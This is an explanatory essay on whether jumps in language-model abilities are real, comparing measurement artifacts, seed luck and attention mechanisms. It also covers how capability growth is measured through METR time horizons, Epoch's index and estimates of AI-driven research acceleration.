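Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On their charts, each point is a different model, and scores stay close to guessing across a wide range of sizes before they climb. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, got almost no three-digit sums right until the version with 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA did the same until the version with 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights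 or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

Some of these jumps surprised experts. Even at its full size of 175 billion weights, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with 540 billion weights and no major change in design.

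Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights did better than chance while much larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also saw that scoring could exaggerate a jump. If an answer counts only when every part is right, small improvements to the parts don't show up in the score. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving among small models whose scores had not improved. But they considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer.

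### Thirty correct tokens

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than that. They start from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each token is L, the model gives the correct token a probability of

p = e^(−L)

An answer of n tokens counts as right only if all n are right. If the tokens are independent, this happens with probability

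whole-answer accuracy = pⁿ

For an answer of 30 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

Between the second row and the last, the model goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, although its accuracy on each token rises by only nine percentage points. Someone who saw only the middle column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

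We can try this on a well-known jump in accuracy on three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Each doubling in size adds about 6 percentage points between the first two models and about 19 between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. But if we treat each answer as three independent digits, the accuracy per digit is about 22%, 43% and 93%. Each doubling then adds about 19 points at first and 13 later, so progress slows down slightly. This calculation is rough because digits depend on each other through carrying and some answers have four digits.

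Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false, so they also tested the idea on real answers. They had models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. Token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct an answer, improved smoothly with model size. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the difference with 100 + 278. An answer of 376 is much closer to the correct 378 than −9.34 is, but both score zero for accuracy.

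A small test can also make a weak ability look like none. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 sums about 90% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, they found that every model in the family did better than chance, even under strict accuracy.

They then examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, one for exactly matching answers and one for choosing the right multiple-choice option. That percentage would mean more if we knew how many tasks used each score, since a very common score will be involved in many jumps whatever causes them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) comes close to treating the other 8% as proof of real jumps.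 They aren't proof, because they appeared under different scores, some of which are also sharp.

The test on LaMDA is more direct, and it partly answers Wei's point about multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score. For a question with two options, this is

Brier score = (1 − p)²

where p is the probability the model gives to the right option, and lower is better. If p rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the ordinary mark for that question goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. With this score, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

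Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted how many photographs had an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and his coauthors claim less than the word "mirage" suggests. They write that some previously reported jumps appear to come from the analysis, and that language models may still have emergent abilities. They could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, the private models behind several of Wei's best multiple-choice examples. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The experiments support that claim for GPT-3's arithmetic and LaMDA's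 multiple-choice tasks, but not for every jump.

### When only the whole answer counts

Wei replied to Schaeffer and colleagues that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine. Similarly, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the intended account, even if every other digit is correct.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete who is learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height she can jump rises gradually as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once she gets close to a meter. Clearing the hurdle is still a real achievement, and it is the right thing to measure if you want to know whether she can finish the race.

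Barak thinks that many useful tasks are like this, especially those that require reasoning. A model that works through a problem in steps may have to get all of them right, because one mistake can make the later steps wrong. The table of 30 tokens applies equally to 30 steps. Improving a model's reliability from 95% to 99% per step more than triples its chance of completing the whole task, which is a real improvement for customers.

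Schaeffer and colleagues show that a model's success rate can rise suddenly without anything sudden happening inside the model, but the sudden rise may still be important.

A smoother score also doesn't necessarily make a jump predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which scores will jump, or when. For addition, we can predict jumps fairly well from the accuracy on each digit. But Barak points out that we often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Finding an obscure bug in a program, for example, is hard to divide this way. Even if developers can predict a model's loss exactly, they may not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

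### Jumps on smoother scales

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, some jumps remain even on a continuous scale, so the choice of score does not explain them all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found one kind of jump by plotting ability against pretraining loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to improve, and that this turning point remained with continuous scores. Plotting against loss puts models of different sizes on one scale, but it doesn't show what changed in the model at the turning point.

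*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much stranger jumps within a single training run. In one test, a prompt contains several solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 did the arithmetic in 81% of cases after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, in none at 2.19 trillion, and in about 82% at 2.21 trillion.

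Someone who tested only the last two checkpoints would report that the model had suddenly learned to ignore a misleading pattern, even though it had already done so at earlier checkpoints. Wen and colleagues also saw the swings when they measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Accuracy on standard tests stayed stable, and a single further training step hardly changed the results, which rules out some simple kinds of noise. They suspect that general and shallow methods compete for limited space in the model and that recent training data affects which kind the model uses, but they haven't identified the methods.

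Probability is also not a neutral scale, even though it is continuous. Researchers can express the same information as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

As the log-odds rise steadily from −3 to 3, the probability goes from about 5% to 95%, with most of the change in the middle. If two methods are nearly equal in strength, a modest change in either could therefore cause a large swing in probability. The swing would be real, because the model's answers do change, but a jump on a continuous scale is not enough to show that something equally sudden happened inside the model.

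### One model size, many outcomes

Wei's charts generally show one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues suspected that many of the jumps on such charts depend on the random seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. By picking different seeds, they could draw a curve over model size that jumped or one that rose almost in a straight line.

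Suppose, for example, that we train ten models at each of four sizes, and every model scores either 5% or 95%.

| Model size | Successful runs out of ten | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 23% | 5% |
| Medium | 4 | 41% | 5% |
| Large | 6 | 59% | 95% |
| Very large | 8 | 77% | 95% |

The chance of success and the mean score both rise in equal steps as models get larger, but the median score jumps from 5% to 95%. No individual model scored near the mean. Some averages over human learners are also far from any individual learner's score.

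With these chances of success, a researcher who did only one run at each size would have about a 54% probability of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the three steps. The researcher would have about a 39% probability of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one had succeeded, and might then look for a flaw in the larger model even though it had failed by chance.

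Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had produced the two clusters. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, a continuous measure, and averaged it across answers. The clusters remained, so the distinction between successful and failed runs was real, even though the chance of success changed gradually.

Model size could still set a true threshold. Zhao and colleagues found that networks with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When they added layers, successful runs first appeared abruptly at three, but a typical run succeeded only in larger networks. A chart with one run per size could easily put the threshold too high, because a network just large enough to succeed would usually fail in a single run.

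Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a finished model with half a billion weights. In each copy, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with new random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored close to zero on the test. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Once MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better.

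Guessing would score 25% on MMLU because each question has four options, so a copy that scores zero isn't giving valid answers. The copies therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format, not in whether they had learned the law or history in the questions. They also shared nearly all of their original training, so they are weaker evidence about luck in full pretraining than 80 separate models would be.

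Averaging over seeds does not always remove a jump either. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Most training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. When sentences that favored the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant training text, mean accuracy over 80 seeds jumped from almost zero to about 80%, so the chance of success itself changed sharply with the data.

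### Showing an earlier checkpoint where to look

Luck can explain why one run succeeds and another fails, but not what the successful run learned. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this using public checkpoints of the Pythia models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

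The tasks were simple. In one, the model is given a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and must supply the missing token. The others were repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Baherwani and colleagues counted an ability as present from the first checkpoint where the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

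On the copying task, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier, but the training step at which they did so varied widely between seeds. Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

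Because probability can exaggerate a sudden change, that curve alone would not settle much. Baherwani and colleagues therefore intervened in the model. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which determines how much information to take from each earlier token. The team compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it and did the following:

1. They gave both checkpoints the same text and recorded where each head in the later one was looking.
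2. They ran the earlier checkpoint again, but made one of its heads look where the same head in the later checkpoint had looked. They repeated this for every head.
3. They selected the 16 heads that raised the probability of the right token most, after excluding heads that had only begun to look more at the first token of the text.
4. They changed these heads together.

The earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could when given the new attention patterns, without further training. In the copying task, the model needed both a head that had learned to look at the previous token and another that had learned to find the token that should come next.

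This is much stronger evidence about the cause than the shape of a curve. Suppose a car won't start, and a mechanic replaces one part with the same part from a working car. If the engine then starts, she knows that everything else was already good enough. A chart of failed attempts followed by a successful one wouldn't have shown her that. Similarly, the earlier Pythia checkpoint could already use the right information when its attention heads were directed to it, but it couldn't yet direct them there itself.

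The experiment doesn't explain why a head learns its pattern at one step in one run and tens of thousands of steps later in another. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads using the same example on which they then measured the improvement, which could make the result look stronger than it is. The sets of important heads for different copying examples overlapped by about 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. That suggests a shared mechanism, but the overlap was far from complete. The experiment also tested only elementary abilities, in models that are tiny by current standards.

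To find out why the patterns take so long to learn, the team trained small transformers on an artificial task. The input is 16 random bits, and each output bit depends on whether three of them add up to an odd number, as in Michaud's tasks. There are 560 possible sets of three. A network that has learned two of the right bits but not the third can't do better than chance, so being nearly right does little to lower the loss. The loss stayed level for long periods between drops, and each drop came when the network learned the right bits for another output.

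When the researchers pushed the network's attention toward the right bits from the start, the long wait disappeared. On a harder version of the task, in which each output depends on eight of the 16 bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned the task in under 1,000 with it. At least in this task, the obstacle was clearly finding which bits to attend to.

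### Which explanation fits which jump

The three explanations are compatible. A model might learn an attention pattern at a random moment, and a strict score might then make the effect look sharper. But the evidence for each explanation comes from different cases.

| Jump | Best current explanation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on arithmetic, as it grows | The measure: whole-answer accuracy and small tests | How the models do the sums |
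| LaMDA on several multiple-choice tasks | The measure: marks that ignore the model's confidence | Whether the same is true of other model families |
| Small transformers adding longer numbers than they trained on | Chance, once the network is large enough | What the successful seeds have in common |
| Altered copies of Qwen2.5 on MMLU | Chance, mostly in learning the answer format | Whether full pretraining varies as much |
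| Pythia on copying and other simple tasks | Mechanism: new attention patterns, at times that depend on chance | Whether harder abilities arrive in the same way |
| Olmo 3 alternating between doing sums and following patterns | None established | Which internal methods compete, if any do |
| PaLM on Word in Context | None established | How often other seeds would succeed, and how smooth scores would change |

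The explanation that applies to Pythia comes closest to what people want when they ask why a model can do something, because it identifies a part of the model and predicts what will happen when someone changes that part. By contrast, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes an argument by Lu and colleagues that many emergent abilities are a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. That may be right, but it doesn't explain how models became able to learn from a prompt. Baherwani's results on repetition begin to explain this for one simple case.

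### What should count as emergence?

Some of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". Wei and colleagues conclude that if an ability is absent from small models and present in large ones, it can't be predicted by extrapolation. This doesn't follow, because in the example with 30 tokens, small models fail and large ones succeed, but anyone who knew the accuracy per token could have predicted it.

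When reviewers discussed the paper online, Joshua Kimrey asked how to tell an emergent ability from behavior that is merely surprising. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík, who wrote *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks Wei's definition leaves out what happens inside the model. He imagines that people had built only large models. They would never have seen a small one fail, so under that definition they couldn't call any ability emergent, even though the models would be the same.

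That is a good objection, but Havlík's own definition has the opposite problem. He calls an ability emergent if we can't deduce it from the behavior of individual neurons. That definition probably covers nearly everything a language model does, including abilities that improve smoothly, so it doesn't help us distinguish a jump from steady progress.

Krakauer and colleagues propose a stricter test for emergence. They report that most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with a sudden appearance. In physics and the study of complex systems, emergence depends on a system becoming organized in a way that permits a much simpler description, and a sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient. An engineer can use such a description to predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without following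 each molecule.

They want evidence that a language model has formed compact internal representations and uses them to do the task. Possible signs include a reorganization as the model grows, a small set of internal building blocks, and success on problems unlike those in its training. A jump in a test score is not enough. They compare it to the sudden improvement in a program that works only after someone writes its last missing loop, which nobody would call the emergence of a new level of organization.

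The small network that learned addition modulo 113 comes close to meeting this standard, because five frequencies describe most of what its many weights do. The attention heads in Pythia give a partial description of a much simpler ability. Krakauer and colleagues also discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like an internal model of the board, which would be a good example of compression. But a later study described it as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used the board model to choose its moves. This dispute is about what the network computes, so it doesn't depend on how quickly the network's score rose.

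## What does it mean to say that capability grows nonlinearly over time?

When people say that AI capability is growing nonlinearly, they usually have in mind a chart with release dates along the bottom and a point for each new model, rather than jumps with model size or during training. The line through those points may be straight or bend up or down. Changing either axis can bend or straighten the line, so we need to name both axes when we call growth nonlinear.

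### Time, computing power or money

Suppose a model's ability rises by one point whenever its developer uses ten times as much computing power, and the developer uses ten times as much each year as the year before. Ability then rises in a straight line when plotted against time, but flattens quickly when plotted against computing power, because the third point takes 100 times as much extra computing power as the first. Someone could truthfully report either steady progress or sharply diminishing returns, depending on which plot they used.

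Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. Combined growth can speed up like this even if no single company's growth rate rises. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company starts at $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

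### Scales that rank and scales with equal steps

The units of ability are a bigger problem than the horizontal axis. An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

The shape of a curve is meaningful in itself only on an interval scale. We can stretch or squeeze an ordinal scale however we like as long as the order stays the same, so a rising curve on it can take any rising shape. On an interval scale we can change only the zero and the size of the unit, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, so a straight line stays straight.

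Here are four imaginary models, released a year apart:

| Year | Success on one-hour tasks | Log-odds of success | Length of task it completes half the time | Doublings since year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.99 | 2 hours | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 1.99 | 4 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 95% | 2.94 | 8 hours | 3 |

Progress across the four models slows down, speeds up or holds steady depending on the unit of measurement. The yearly gains shrink from 23 to 15 to 7 in percentage points, but grow from 1 to 2 to 4 in hours. They are equal or nearly equal in log-odds and in doublings.

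Equal differences in task length aren't necessarily equal differences in ability. Going from four-hour to eight-hour tasks adds more hours than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but it may not be a bigger improvement in the model.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

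1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity while METR times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length t of the task. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

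The curve is

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where α is higher for more able models and β is the amount of log-odds lost each time the task doubles in length. If β is 1, this formula produces the imaginary models in the table.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, though the model usually works much faster. The model's chance of success is about even across such tasks overall, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also compares models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced employee.

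METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR published a further update on November 20, 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

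Growth at a constant doubling time is exponential. It curves steeply upward in hours but is a straight line in doublings. Whether METR's line is straight even in doublings is harder to tell. In January, METR recalculated the doubling time after changing its tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days (old scores for the earliest models) |
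| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, which suggests that growth has been faster than exponential. But the doubling time also fell when METR changed the tasks, mostly because the new tasks lowered its estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

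Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, a range of almost four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day pace. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were few left that could show its limit. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

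### Is each doubling an equal step?

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for a model by the same amount every time it doubles in length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The curve f was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

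METR's overall trend held up well. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability itself, the α in the formula, the rescaled values were almost identical to METR's original horizons. So the chart seems to measure some kind of ability in roughly equal steps, even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this will continue for much longer tasks, where the curve could be flat or steep again.

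*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human task times would affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying every task length by 2.3 leaves the number of doublings between two models unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR might have introduced one, for example, by hiring stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

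*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a broader objection, based on data from OpenAI and Google about their own employees' work with AI. An extrapolation to September 2026 gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing the same models still leaves 33-fold and 41-fold gaps.

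METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that it expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Naam's critics also suggested that some of the real tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. A constant proportional gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real work wouldn't change the doubling time. Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict is more important, because it would mean that the trend doesn't hold for real work.

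*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers some work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

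### Epoch's index

The research group Epoch AI doesn't use hours. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

A model gets a high ability score if it does well on benchmarks where most others fail. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. But equal steps are meaningful if the formula holds, because each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on both easy and hard tests.

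The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, but we can't tell from even the highest number whether a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models, which top the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard that Epoch expects of employees. Nguyen and Fithian also note that most people can picture a four-hour task, while a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

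Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted straight and bending trend lines to four measures of progress and tested which better predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures, including the index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Acceleration in the logarithm is a much stronger claim than acceleration in hours, because it means the time horizon is doubling more quickly than before.

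### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

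The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR thinks the uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval and would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

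"Twice as fast" here means twice as many index points per year. On another scale, the ratio would be different. Suppose a model's time horizon used to grow from 1 hour to 4 hours in a year, which is two doublings. At twice the pace, it would double four times and reach 16 hours, gaining 15 hours instead of 3, or five times as many.

Anyone who reports a ratio of two slopes also assumes that the slope changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, but no other change of pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. dprkay also wonders whether such an index is biased toward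 straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI's help with the research. On the simplest reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. METR does think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

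The exact size of the speedup matters to Anthropic's safety commitments. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report, but the measurements are too uncertain to distinguish that figure from 2. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

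Still, some results would show that METR was wrong. dprkay gives the recent trend as about 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If researchers retested the old and new models on fresh benchmarks and found the same slope in both periods, there would be no acceleration. If Anthropic's next models gain only about 15 points in a year, the acceleration was temporary or was really a jump. The 80% figure is harder to refute because it depends on what would have happened without AI's help. It would look much too high if the pace hardly dropped when researchers worked without AI, or if a company that used little AI in its research had sped up just as much.

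No comparable result from the next model could refute the claim that models are "taking off" or "maturing" until the speaker specifies which column the claim is about. Both words fit the four imaginary models, because their task lengths take off while their percentages level off, as a teenager's height does.

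## What definitions and measurements would make these claims testable?

We need to know seven things, including the unit of measurement, before we can test a claim that a model practiced, grokked or suddenly improved.

| What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact task, including which problems the model never trained on | Giving a narrow skill a broad name, as with the "reading comprehension" test that mostly required only one sentence |
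| The experience counted: steps, tokens, passes through the data or scored attempts | Treating all experience as equal, although Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text helps less and less after about four passes |
| The measurement scale | Mistaking the effect of strict scoring for a sudden change, as with GPT-3's arithmetic |
| Thresholds and the length of the run, fixed in advance | Picking whichever cutoff or moment looks best, which would have made four of Ootani's runs seem to beat the ceiling on their accuracy |
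| The result to expect if the claim is false | Reading meaning into a chance pattern, which Muckatira and colleagues guarded against with random splits |
| The number of seeds | Mistaking luck for an effect, since the number of processor threads alone could decide whether one of Ootani's seeds succeeded |
| An intervention that should change the result | Mistaking something that accompanies an ability for its cause, which Baherwani and colleagues avoided by giving an earlier checkpoint a later one's attention patterns |

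The number of seeds limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose researchers train three copies of a model one way and three another way, each with a different seed, and every copy in the first group beats every copy in the second. Even if the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20. With five copies in each group, it would happen one time in 252.

Thresholds matter most for grokking, because its definition depends on them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines the grokking delay as a ratio:

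delay = step at which withheld accuracy reaches the threshold / step at which training accuracy reaches it

Zhao warns that moving the threshold from 95% to 99% can change the result. For example, a network might reach 95% on its training examples at step 900 and on withheld examples at step 20,000, a delay ratio of about 22. If the same network reaches 99% on its training examples at step 1,000 and on withheld examples at step 80,000, the ratio at that threshold is 80.

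### Steps, axes and gaps between checkpoints

Researchers should report both the number of training steps and the number of tokens, because neither is always the better measure of a model's experience. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that many language models go through phases in which their predictions first depend heavily on how common each word is, then more on short sequences of words. If the number of tokens determined when these phases occur, models that trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step should have needed four times as many steps as models that trained on 2 million. They generally needed fewer.

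They should also say whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from step 1,000 to step 10,000 is the same as from 10,000 to 100,000. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most earlier studies of abrupt changes reported them only after putting training steps or computing power on a logarithmic scale.

This choice can make the same change look sudden or gradual. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that a Pythia model with a billion weights went from about 50% to over 90% on a test of subject-verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, out of 286 billion. In the best-known grokking run, accuracy on withheld entries rose mostly between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. If both axes start at the first training step, the two rises take up very different shares of the chart:

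| Rise in accuracy | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia on subject-verb agreement | 1.4% | 29% |
| The grokking run on withheld entries | 90% | 17% |

When training steps are plotted on a linear axis, the Pythia model seems to learn agreement instantly, while the famous example of grokking improves slowly over most of the run. The grokking run is still surprising because the improvement came so late, but it looks sudden only on a logarithmic axis.

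Researchers also can't see what happens between checkpoints. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), one internal measure drops sharply between neighboring checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so the drop could have taken anywhere from 1 to 256 steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of Pythia. Eleven are from the first 512 steps, but after step 3,000 they are 10,000 steps apart. The paper's first checkpoint of OLMo 2, another open model, is at step 1,000, so the paper can't date anything OLMo 2 learned before then.

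Change-point detection is a family of statistical methods for finding where a series of measurements shifts from one level to another. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model on 100 million words for 30,800 steps and tested it on all 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP, the grammar test. At each checkpoint, they measured how much more the incorrect sentences surprised the model than the correct ones. They then looked for the change with a method called CUSUM, which tries every checkpoint as a dividing line and picks the one with the largest value of

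|average after the line − average before the line|

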